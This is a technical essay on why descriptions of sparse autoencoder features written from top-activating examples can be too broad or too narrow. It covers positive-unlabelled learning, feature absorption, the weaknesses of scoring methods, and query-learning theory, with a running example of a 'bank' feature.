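p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) · c.

A standard classifier trained to separate labelled inputs from unlabelled ones can estimate the probability that an input is labelled. Dividing this estimate by c, the probability that a positive input is labelled, gives the probability that the input is positive. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labelled examples held out from training. These examples are certainly positive, so the output for each should be c. In a test with artificial data, 20 such examples gave an estimate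 of 0.193 when the true value was 0.2.

They also tried the method on 2,453 records from a database of proteins that carry substances across cell membranes and 4,906 unlabelled records from a general protein database. Earlier work had identified 348 of the unlabelled records as positive, so they could check the results. A classifier trained with all the correct labels reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.947. A version of their method that gives each unlabelled record a weight as a possible positive reached 0.942 without the correct labels for those records.

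Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" in any context, and someone publishes a random 40 of the 200 snippets that activate it. The list will include about four of the 20 riverside "bank" snippets and 36 of the 180 others, or about 20% of each group. It will include none of the 480 river snippets without "bank", though we would expect some of them to appear if the feature responded to all river text. Dividing the listed share of each group by c = 0.2 gives an estimated probability of activation of 100% for both kinds of "bank" snippet and zero for everything else, which is correct. The unlabelled snippets therefore provide much of the information that negative examples would.

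If the list instead contains the twenty strongest snippets, all the riverside "bank" snippets have labels and none of the other 180 do. The true value of c is 0.1, but the estimate is 1 because the classifier can separate labelled from unlabelled snippets perfectly. The method therefore gives 20 activating snippets instead of 200, and none that use "bank" outside river text. The labelled and unlabelled data contain no evidence of this error.

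Later methods relax the assumption of completely random selection. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) allows the chance of a label to depend on some of an input's attributes. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that people may label the examples that are "more obviously positive", as happens with top-activating snippets. It proposes a way to include the labelling mechanism in the learning method and examines what can be learned when that mechanism is only partly understood.

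If we know each positive's chance of selection, we can divide by that chance instead of by a single c. Suppose the list includes every riverside "bank" snippet but only one in nine of the others. Dividing the label rates by 1 and 1/9 gives both groups a 100% probability of activation. But the other "bank" snippets have no chance of appearing in a list of the top twenty, so we would be dividing zero by zero. We would need the feature's value on at least one of them.

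## Errors in descriptions written from activating examples

As learning theory predicts, a description written from the snippets that activate a feature most strongly can be too narrow or too broad. Researchers have found both errors in real networks, along with exceptions that SAE training creates. Automated scores often miss these errors, largely because scoring rarely includes the non-activating snippets that would expose them.

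### Strong snippets and mixed snippets

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing activating snippets on more than 500 SAE features. They gave the explainer the strongest snippets, a random sample of all the activating ones, or a sample spread evenly over the feature's activation range. A scorer then used each description to classify 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets. Ten of the activating snippets came from each tenth of the feature's activations, ranked by strength, so a description that fitted only the strongest ones would score lower.

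The table gives median results on two tests. In detection, the scorer decides whether a snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

| Snippets shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
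| None (a random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

These medians are close together, but the choice of snippets matters much more for some features. For one feature, the explainer used the strongest snippets to write a description of buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A description written from snippets across the whole range also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature apparently responds to a string of letters, and most strongly when the word is "buffer".

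For another feature, the strongest snippets gave a better description than the mixed ones. The description from the strongest snippets was about food and leftovers, and it scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The mixed snippets gave a vague description about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The weaker snippets in the mix may have had little to do with food, just as the weakest activations of the Arabic-script feature are mostly on other text. A description broad enough to cover every unrelated snippet fits almost any text.

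Paulo and colleagues saw the same trade-off across their sample. Descriptions based on the strongest snippets were better at excluding non-activating text but missed more of the weaker activations. Scoring the descriptions only on the strongest snippets would not reveal these misses.

Giving the explainer more activating snippets raised the median detection score only slightly, from 0.71 with 10 snippets to 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by a person scored about the same as those written by the usual explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. Some features may have no good short description, but these results suggest that a more capable explainer with more positive examples would not remove most of the errors.

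### Descriptions that change with the corpus

The pattern in the strongest examples also depends on which text the examples are drawn from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before language models were used to write descriptions. They ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a language model from Google, and read the ten sentences in a collection that activated a given neuron most strongly.

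The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer had a different theme in each collection of text. On a question-and-answer website, they were questions about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have had a clear description and no reason to doubt it.

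Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to that pattern in general.

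Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar internal states, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one dataset can be about something quite different from those in another. They recommend testing every description on several datasets.

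SAE features may suffer less from this problem. Paulo and colleagues got median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76 with snippets from two collections. But both collections were broad samples of text, so we can learn little from the comparison about a corpus as narrow as questions about songs.

### Exceptions that other features take over

SAE training can create the kind of narrow exception that positive examples are worst at revealing. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seems to respond to tokens starting with S and classifies such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short". A second feature, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", activates instead.

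The penalty on large feature values causes the "starts with S" feature to be inactive on the token "short". Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the token "short" contains both. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two values of 1, so the penalty is 2. If the "short" feature instead has a direction halfway between the two, it can reproduce the token exactly with a single value of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41. The SAE gets this lower penalty only if the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

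Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. After the researchers changed the data so that the second direction occurred only with the first, the SAE's first feature stopped activating whenever the second direction was present.

Tests on Gemma also showed that the "short" feature takes over the main feature's role of representing "starts with S". Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's is, but its value on "short" is about five times as high, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing the "starts with S" part of its direction first eliminated this effect.

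To measure how common this is, the group trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the first letter from the network's internal state using labelled examples. The absorption rate is

absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly,

where a token counts as absorbed if the main features for its letter are silent and one other feature clearly does their job. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, several hundred in all, and was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active at a time. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out cases in which the main feature is only weakened or several features share the work.

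No list of activating snippets would reveal that "short" is an exception. The list would show "sun", "seven" and "street", but the absence of "short" would mean little because most other words that start with S would be absent too.

Kim and colleagues report a similar case from a trial of DECODE, their system for checking descriptions. One feature activated on words that begin with "sta", including "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another feature activated only on "state". Each description looked faithful on its own, and an expert noticed the gap only because DECODE showed the two features side by side.

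The three experts in the trial each ended up with between 18 and 57 of the 16,384 features in arbitrary splits of this kind. That is a small share, but the system set aside features whose directions were not similar enough to another's, so the experts never saw those features as pairs.

A feature can also cover just one context of a broader concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes pairs of features that have nearly the same direction but activate in different places. In one pair, one feature responded to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". They activated 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. The paper suggests that an SAE could split a concept such as colour in the same way, with each feature active only when some unrelated condition also holds. An explainer that saw colours in every snippet could easily leave out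 that condition and describe the feature as "colour".

### Matching texts that fail to activate

The "short" and "state" cases each involve a known word. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for failures without specifying the kind of exception in advance. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating snippets for a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it.

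One study sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with a million features and kept 2,061. The rest were too rare or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own snippets. Of those kept, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Even in this group, 82 features activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

Some of the 82 may have scored 0.5 or lower by chance. With only ten texts, a feature that activates on 80% of such texts in the long run would still score that low about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or lower, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 that did.

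To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, human annotators compared them with the activating snippets without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating snippets, compared with 83% for real activating snippets. They judged only one of 62 failed texts unrelated.

GPT-4.1-mini was given no descriptions, so bad descriptions did not cause these failures. Tian and colleagues had tried adding automated descriptions to the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They read samples and concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general. So a description can be broader than the pattern in the snippets and, separately, that pattern can be broader than the feature.

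Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider. Researchers often prefer wide SAEs because their features look more specific and get better scores, so low sensitivity may become more common as those scores improve.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A description can easily score well and still miss exceptions. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature with perfect scores whose description begins by naming the verb "search" or its variants. Yet the feature does not activate on the word "Search" in one of its activating passages. The scorer classified 50 activating passages and 50 random non-activating ones, and evidently none of them revealed the mistake.

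Three scores are in common use.

| Score | What the scorer reads besides the description | What it returns | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A text | A value for each token | Correlation with the real values |
| Detection | Several snippets | Yes or no for each snippet | Balanced accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Several snippets with marked tokens | Yes or no for each set of marks | Balanced accuracy |

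For simulation, let a be the real value at a token, p the predicted value, and ā and p̄ their averages over all tokens. The score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²].

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real values, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The texts are usually a mix of the strongest examples and random ones.

Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in text about rivers, but is described as responding to "bank" anywhere. For simplicity, each snippet gets a single value of 1 or 0. Over the whole corpus of 10,000 snippets, r would be only 0.31, because the description wrongly predicts activation on 180 snippets. But a test with the five strongest snippets and five random ones would contain none of those 180 about 91% of the time, and r would then be 1. The error usually goes undetected because of the sampling rather than the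 formula. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same point about features that respond to a residue only in certain contexts. A simulation score reflects the restriction only if the sample includes enough places where the residue occurs but the feature doesn't activate.

Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, which *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes as

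½ (TP / all positives + TN / all negatives).

TP is the number of positives the scorer accepts, and TN is the number of negatives it rejects. In detection, the positives are activating snippets and the negatives are non-activating ones. The scorer doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature, so a description with the right topic can score well even if it names the wrong token.

In fuzzing, the positives are snippets with the activating tokens marked. EleutherAI first made the negatives by marking the wrong tokens in activating snippets. *Kronecker Factorization* makes half of its negatives this way and the other half by marking random tokens in non-activating snippets.

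Fuzzing cannot expose the error in our example if all the negatives come from activating snippets. Every snippet is then a riverside scene, with correct marks on "bank" and incorrect marks on words such as "heron", so the description "the word 'bank' in any context" scores 100%. Including non-activating snippets would help only if one of them used "bank" outside river text and had that word marked.

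The scores can therefore disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "is" in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because the scorer recognised the marked verbs but could not predict which sentences would activate the feature. A feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could easily accept marked addresses but could not tell from the description which part of an address activated the feature.

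### Random and hard negatives

The non-activating snippets in a detection test are usually a random sample. The table shows how this affects our four descriptions when the feature responds only to "bank" in river text. In the last column, the random snippets are replaced with hard negatives. Half of these use "bank" outside river text, and half are about rivers but don't contain "bank".

| Description | Precision in the corpus | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, hard negatives |
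|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in river text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Bank" anywhere | 10% | 99.1% | 75% |
| River text | 4% | 97.6% | 75% |
| Any text | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |

A description that matches any snippet containing "bank" covers all 20 activating snippets and correctly excludes 9,800 of the 9,980 others, or 98.2%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 98.2%, or 99.1%. Yet nine out of ten snippets it covers do not activate the feature. Balanced accuracy is still high because it gives activating and non-activating snippets equal weight, while the corpus has 499 non-activating snippets for every activating one. The 1.8% error rate on non-activating snippets therefore produces 180 false positives, nine times the number of activating snippets.

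These are average scores. About 16% of tests with 100 random negatives would contain no snippet with "bank" outside river text, and in those tests the wrong description would tie with the right one. Real features and their near misses are much rarer than the ones in this example. Paulo and colleagues explain that random snippets can't show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a particular context, because few of them contain the token.

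A description that is too narrow is easier to catch if the test uses a random sample of activating snippets. If a feature responds to "bank" anywhere but is described as responding to it only in river text, and a tenth of the activating snippets are river text, the scorer accepts only that tenth and rejects all the non-activating snippets. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets, the score is 55%. If the test instead uses the twenty strongest activating snippets, and these are all riverside scenes, the score is 100%.

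Single exceptions to a description are the hardest to catch. Suppose a feature activates on 199 of the 200 snippets containing "bank". A test with 100 random negatives has about a 1% chance of including the exception, and even then the score of the description "'bank' anywhere in the snippet" drops by only half a percentage point.

With hard negatives, the score for the description "'bank' anywhere" falls to 75%, because it wrongly accepts half of them. The score depends on the mix of hard negatives. It would be 50% if they all used "bank" outside river text, and 100% if they were all river snippets without "bank". Scores from projects that use different hard negatives are therefore not directly comparable. The description's precision, which is 10%, also can't be inferred from the 75% score. A researcher could estimate it by sampling snippets that contain "bank" and looking up the feature's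 values on them.

One way to find hard negatives is to look for snippets that activate a feature with a similar direction. Paulo and colleagues suggest this and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions did not distinguish between similar features. EleutherAI tried the method but kept the results in an appendix, because its approach did not fully account for similar features being active on the same text. The method would work well for finding the "state" exception, since another feature is active there instead. It might not help with texts on which no similar feature is active.

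The texts that Tian and colleagues generated are also hard negatives when they fail to activate the feature. People could hardly distinguish most of them from activating snippets, so a scorer given an accurate summary of those snippets would probably predict that these texts activate the feature too. A feature that scores at least 0.9 against ordinary negatives could score much lower against these.

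### Scores that ignore the description

Random negatives can also be easy for a reason unrelated to their content. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested simple rules that use only how the software built each test item, not the description or the item's words. The test items came from Neuronpedia, a public website with examples and descriptions of SAE features.

Neuronpedia's fuzzing software marks a token in an activating snippet only if its value is at least 30% of the highest value in that snippet. But it sets the number of marks in non-activating snippets by counting all active tokens, including weak ones. Non-activating snippets therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule that rejects any snippet with exactly the number of marks set for non-activating snippets reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 0.838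 for language models that had read the descriptions. A version of the rule without access to that number reached 0.902 on another 500 features, where the language models reached 0.844.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's released test files list the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly first. On 400 neurons, a rule that used only this order scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions scored 0.160.

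The language models may not have used these clues. Chen found no sign that they followed the number of marks, and removing the clue did not change the average score of the one model he retested. He also did not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. On ordinary text without the clues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real values. The correlation fell to 0.013 when he shuffled the descriptions between features, so the descriptions do contain real information. But a score of 0.84 is poor evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score 0.97 on the same items. Chen recommends publishing both scores.

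### Scoring without a description

A description can score low because it is bad or because the feature has no clear pattern. To separate these causes, Paulo and Belrose (2026) left out the description in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. Their judge sees four snippets that activate the feature and one "intruder" that does not, and has to pick out the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

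People picked the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features, and 78% of the time when the activating snippets came from the strongest part of the activation range. About a third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores, so a language model can do most of the judging.

The intruder test measures whether the activating snippets have something recognisable in common. It doesn't establish what they share, and it gives little information about where the pattern ends, because the intruder activates some other feature and need not closely resemble the activating snippets. For example, given four riverside snippets containing "bank" and a soup recipe, a judge will choose the recipe as the intruder whether the feature responds to rivers, to "bank" or to both.

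Paulo and Belrose also tried a harder version in which all five snippets activate the same feature, but one at a different strength. When four snippets were among the strongest and one was among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. So for some features, weak activations look noticeably different from strong ones, which helps explain why descriptions based on the top snippets miss the weak activations. With four weak snippets and one strong one, accuracy was only about 13%, worse than guessing.

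### Testing the scores

Nobody knows the correct description of a learned feature, so a good way to test a score for descriptions is to introduce an error on purpose and see whether the score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues start with a concept that fits a unit well. In one test they add positive labels to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad, and in another they remove correct labels, which makes it too narrow. Most of the scores they examined failed at least one test.

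Balanced accuracy can miss an overly broad description of a rare feature. Suppose a description covers the 20 snippets that activate a feature and 20 others. Its precision is 50%, but it excludes 99.8% of the non-activating snippets, so its balanced accuracy is 99.9%. Its correlation with the feature over the whole corpus would fall from 1 to 0.71, which is much easier to notice.

Zhang and Wang tested whether scores can detect errors about the strength of activation. They made 80 artificial features and gave each one a correct description and another that swapped the inputs with high and medium values. Their own method shows the scorer three inputs with low, medium and high values and asks it to rank them. It gave the correct description a better score for all 80 features. Predicting values in fixed steps did so for 67, and none of the yes-or-no methods did so for more than 22. The yes-or-no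 methods were unlikely to detect the error because both descriptions imply that the feature is active on the same inputs. Their failure matters only if a description is also meant to predict strength.

They also point out that purely random test sets can hide a description's omissions. Suppose a feature responds to rare mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a description that mentions only Socrates will look perfect because the scorer correctly predicts "inactive" every time. Balanced test sets include activating examples, which avoids this problem only if the examples come from both topics.

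Kim and colleagues compared experts' judgements with an automatic rule that sorted features by DECODE's default score thresholds. They checked both against labels that one of the researchers had assigned with help from a language model. The rule labelled 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained. The experts recognised between 67% and 87% of these features, but they were worse than the rule at recognising features with good descriptions. The reference labels are also judgements based mainly on activating examples, so this test is better at finding features without a pattern than descriptions with hidden exceptions.

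### Search and triage

An inexact description can still be useful. Someone searching a million features for any connected with banks would want to find the riverbank feature, and a description saying that it responds to "bank" anywhere would lead them to it. If a description is too broad, they have to do some extra checking, but if it is too narrow, the feature might not appear in their search results. EleutherAI proposes working in this way, using cheap methods to map out the relevant features and more expensive ones to refine the descriptions that matter.

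Rough measurements can also help researchers decide which features to examine closely. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used two easy-to-measure signals to choose features for a more resource-intensive intruder test. One signal was how consistently a feature activated on a single type of residue. Nine of the ten features that did well on both signals passed the test. However, selecting on both signals found five fewer good features than a longer list ranked by the residue signal alone.

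Broad descriptions are more dangerous when people assume that something is absent because its feature is inactive. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests, which would be a poor guide to how a model handles such requests if it activated on only some of them. Chanin and colleagues raise the same concern about features that people might use to track bias or deception. If an auditor used our riverbank feature to look for text about loans because it was described as activating on "bank" anywhere, the auditor would miss every loan snippet in the corpus, even though that description scored 99.1%.

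## The theoretical value of negative and contrastive examples

A test with random non-activating snippets often misses the few that would expose a bad description. In theory, though, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that random examples with correct labels are enough for a learner to make its probability of error fall exponentially with the number of examples. This holds for every countable class, including those that can't be identified from positive examples alone.

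But an exponential fall can be slow. Suppose a feature activates on all but one of the 200 snippets containing "bank". We would need about 30,000 random draws from our corpus of 10,000 snippets to have a 95% chance of seeing the exception. A learner can often learn from far fewer examples if it chooses its own inputs, or if someone who knows the labels chooses informative ones.

### Angluin's queries

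*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that ask questions instead of waiting for examples. In a membership query, the learner picks one input and finds out whether it is positive. In the other kinds of query, the learner proposes a whole set, such as all the inputs that fit a description. If the answer is no, the learner also receives a counterexample.

| Query | Question | Counterexample | Error it can expose |
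|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Does this input activate the feature? | None | Either, if the learner picks the right input |
| Subset | Do all inputs that the description covers activate the feature? | A covered input that does not activate it | Overgeneralization |
| Superset | Does the description cover all activating inputs? | An activating input that it leaves out | Undergeneralization |
| Equivalence | Is the description exactly right? | An input of either kind | Either, but the learner can't choose which |

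Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" in any context and the description is "river text". A subset query returns one of the 480 river snippets without the word, and a superset query returns one of the 180 "bank" snippets that are not about rivers. An equivalence query could return either. If it returns a snippet about a loan, the researcher might broaden the description to "'bank' or river text", which still wrongly covers the 480 river snippets, so the next equivalence query would have to return one of those.

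A stream of positive examples eventually provides a counterexample to every superset query whose answer is no, but never to a subset query.

*Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys models that add limited negative data to a full set of positive examples. In one of them, the learner receives a negative counterexample when its guess covers something outside the target. A learner with unlimited computing power can then learn every countable class, because the counterexamples rule out overly broad guesses, which positive examples can't do. *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, also by Jain and Kinber, shows that when the learner must be a computer program, positive examples and counterexamples sometimes can't replace a full set of labelled examples.

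A researcher can answer a membership query by running the network on one input. The other queries concern every possible input, so outside a finite corpus nobody can answer them exactly. Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query is a random test. For the i-th query, the learner draws

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

labelled examples. If the description agrees with all of them, the learner accepts it, and otherwise it uses a disagreement as the counterexample. A description that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs passes the i-th test with a probability of at most δ/2ⁱ. Over any number of tests, these probabilities add up to at most δ.

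With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first test requires 369 snippets. If a feature responds to "bank" only in river text, that would almost certainly be enough to reject the description "'bank' anywhere", which is wrong on 1.8% of the corpus. Rarer features need much larger tests. If a feature activates on one snippet in 10,000, even the description "no text" is wrong on only 0.01% of snippets, and rejecting it with the same confidence requires 36,889 snippets.

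### One input among 2ⁿ

Membership queries can also be very inefficient. If exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones activates the feature, an opponent can answer "no" to every query until only one string is left. Each answer eliminates a single candidate, so the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, or 1,048,575 when n = 20.

Angluin showed that equivalence and subset queries don't help find the only string that activates a feature if the learner may propose only sets from its hypothesis class. The counterexample to a wrong guess can be the guessed string itself, which rules out no other string. But a single superset query is enough, because the counterexample to a wrong guess must be the activating string. A single positive example would also identify that string.

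When a feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, researchers who start with activating snippets avoid most of the difficulty of finding inputs that activate it. Without those snippets, they would have to guess.

The situation reverses if we know that a feature activates on every "bank" snippet with at most one exception. Any of the 200 snippets could be the exception, or there might be none. Positive examples help little, and a learner using membership queries may have to check all 200 snippets, even if it can also make superset queries. A single subset query about "the word 'bank'" either returns the exception or confirms that there is none.

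For some classes, none of Angluin's query types is efficient. In a construction called the "double sunflower", each of N candidates covers one input that no other candidate covers, and leaves out one input that all the others cover. Whenever the learner proposes a wrong candidate, the counterexample can be one of that candidate's two inputs, which rules out only that candidate. Even with all the query types in the table and two more that Angluin defined, the learner may need N − 1 queries.

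These lower bounds depend on requiring the learner to propose a set from its class. If it may propose any set, it can propose the set of inputs that more than half of the remaining candidates cover. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so log₂ N queries are enough. For the 10¹²⁰ English descriptions of up to thirty words, that is about 400 queries. Computing the majority is difficult, however, because keeping an explicit list of candidates is infeasible in most cases, as Angluin notes.

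### Removing one attribute at a time

Membership queries are much more useful once the learner has an activating input to modify. Angluin used this idea to learn descriptions that list alternative combinations of attributes, such as "'bank' with rivers, or 'bank' with loans". The method assumes that adding an attribute to an activating input never deactivates the feature.

The learner starts with a description that covers nothing and repeats three steps:

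1. Obtain an activating input that the current description leaves out.
2. Remove its attributes one at a time. If the feature stays active without an attribute, leave it out, and otherwise put it back.
3. Add the remaining combination to the description as a new alternative.

Suppose the input is a snippet about a heron on a riverbank, with three attributes: the word "bank", rivers and birds. The feature stays active when the bird is removed, but not when the river or the word "bank" is removed, so the learner adds "'bank' with rivers".

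With n attributes and m alternatives, the method needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. A feature with four alternatives among 20 attributes would need at most five equivalence queries and 80 membership queries. The description never overgeneralizes, so every counterexample is an activating input. A varied supply of activating snippets could therefore replace the equivalence queries, although the learner could not be certain it had found every alternative. The learner's only negative examples are modified inputs that do not activate the feature.

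The assumption about adding attributes rules out exceptions, so the method could not learn, for example, that a feature activates on all words starting with S except "short".

### The nearest input with the opposite label

Mansouri and colleagues (2025) study learning from contrastive examples, in which each membership query also returns a second labelled input, chosen by a rule the learner knows. In their minimum distance model, this is the closest input to the queried one with the opposite label. In their proximity model, the learner chooses a radius and receives an input within that radius of the queried one that has the opposite label, or is told that there is none.

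Contrastive examples can reduce the number of queries needed to identify a feature. Suppose a feature activates on years up to some cutoff between 1000 and 2023, which gives 1,024 possibilities. With membership queries alone, the learner can find the cutoff in ten queries by halving the range each time. In the minimum distance model, it needs only one query. If it asks about 1500 and learns that 1500 is active and that the nearest inactive year is 1946, the cutoff must be 1945.

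Mansouri and colleagues analyse the same problem for a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. Locating it to within ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) membership queries, but one query that returns the nearest contrast locates it exactly. The proximity model is no better than membership queries here, up to a constant factor. For example, if the learner asks about 1500 with a radius of 500, the reply could be 2000, which leaves every year from 1500 to 1999 as a possible cutoff.

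The saving is larger for a feature that requires each of k measurements to lie within its own range, which makes it a rectangle in k dimensions. If every measurement runs from 0 to 1, locating the rectangle's 2k sides takes on the order of k log(1/ε) membership queries. With the nearest contrasts, it takes only two queries if distance is the sum of the differences in each measurement.

Suppose the activating inputs form a rectangle with its lowest corner at (0.3, 0.2) and its highest at (0.6, 0.5). The learner first queries (0, 0), which is inactive, and receives the nearest activating point, (0.3, 0.2). It then queries (1, 1) and receives (0.6, 0.5). These two corners determine the rectangle, and the same two queries work in any number of dimensions. If a queried corner is active, it is also a corner of the rectangle. The proximity model takes at most on the order of log(k/ε) queries, because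 the learner can search for the right radius by repeated halving.

### Knowing how the contrast was chosen

These results hold only if the learner knows the rule for choosing contrasts. In the example with years, the labels show only that 1500 is active and 1946 is not, which leaves 446 possible cutoffs. The learner can reject 445 of them because it knows that no inactive year is closer to 1500 than 1946 is. An explainer that received the same two years without this information could not reject those cutoffs.

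If we allow any rule for choosing a contrast, the contrast can simply encode the correct description. With infinitely many inputs, we could number the inputs and the descriptions and always return input 17 when description 17 is correct. Mansouri and colleagues prove that some rule of this general kind identifies any countable class with one query, so they concentrate on rules based on natural distances.

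Depending on how distance is measured, a contrast can identify a feature exactly or reveal almost nothing about it. Suppose each input has m attributes, each present or absent, and a feature activates whenever a certain combination of them is present. The distance between two inputs is the number of attributes on which they differ. A learner limited to membership queries, which ask whether a given input activates the feature, may need m of them to find the combination. If the learner is also shown the nearest contrasting input, it needs only one query, about an input with no attributes, because the closest activating input has exactly the required combination.

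Mansouri and colleagues then add one attribute that reverses the feature's response to every input. Changing this attribute gives a nearest contrast whatever the required combination is, so the contrasts provide no useful information and the learner again needs m queries.

They call this class somewhat unnatural, but a similar problem arises with ordered rules and exceptions, which are common in ordinary descriptions. In the hard cases, one attribute always activates the feature, and a second keeps it inactive when the first is absent. When both are absent, only one combination of the other m − 2 attributes activates it. The nearest contrasts mostly involve the first two attributes, so the learner again has to search for one input among many. This takes at least 2^(m−2) − 1 queries, or 262,143 for 20 attributes.

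A distance measure for text could also favour some contrasts over others. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in text about rivers, such as "The heron stood on the bank of the river". If distance is the number of words changed, replacing "bank" with "edge" gives one of the nearest contrasts. This pair shows that the word matters, but it doesn't rule out that the feature responds to "bank" in any context. To test whether the river matters too, the researcher would need a more distant input, such as a sentence about a bank loan.

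If all different inputs count as equally far apart, the contrastive example can be any input with the opposite label. Mansouri and colleagues show that such examples save at most two queries compared with a learner that can make membership queries and request a positive or a negative example. This case is the closest to pairing an activating snippet with an arbitrary non-activating one.

### Imperfect contrasts

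In practice, a researcher can rarely be sure of finding the nearest contrast. Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, studied learning when the contrast is only approximately the nearest. They considered features that activate when a weighted sum of k measurements reaches a threshold, so the activating inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. When the contrast is exactly the nearest, one query identifies any half-space, which they say may make the learning problem trivial.

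In this model, if the queried input is at distance r from the boundary, the contrast can be up to f(r) away from the ideal one. The function f never decreases as r grows, so queries near the boundary get more accurate contrasts. The table shows the order of the number of queries when f(r) is r²/4 and the inputs are spread evenly over a line of length one or a ball of diameter one.

| Class | Membership queries only | Imperfect contrasts | Perfect contrasts |
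|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a line | log(1/ε) | log log(1/ε) | 1 |
| Half-space with its boundary through the centre | k log(1/ε) | 1 | 1 |
| Any half-space | At least (1/ε)^((k−1)/(k+1)) | log log(1/ε), give or take log k | 1 |

For a general half-space, the learner first asks about the centre of the ball, which is at most 1/2 from the boundary if the boundary crosses the ball. It then asks about each contrast it receives. The first contrast is within 1/16 of the boundary, the second within 1/1,024, and the third within about one four-millionth. The learner then estimates the boundary as the hyperplane through the latest contrast, perpendicular to the line between that contrast and the input it had asked about.

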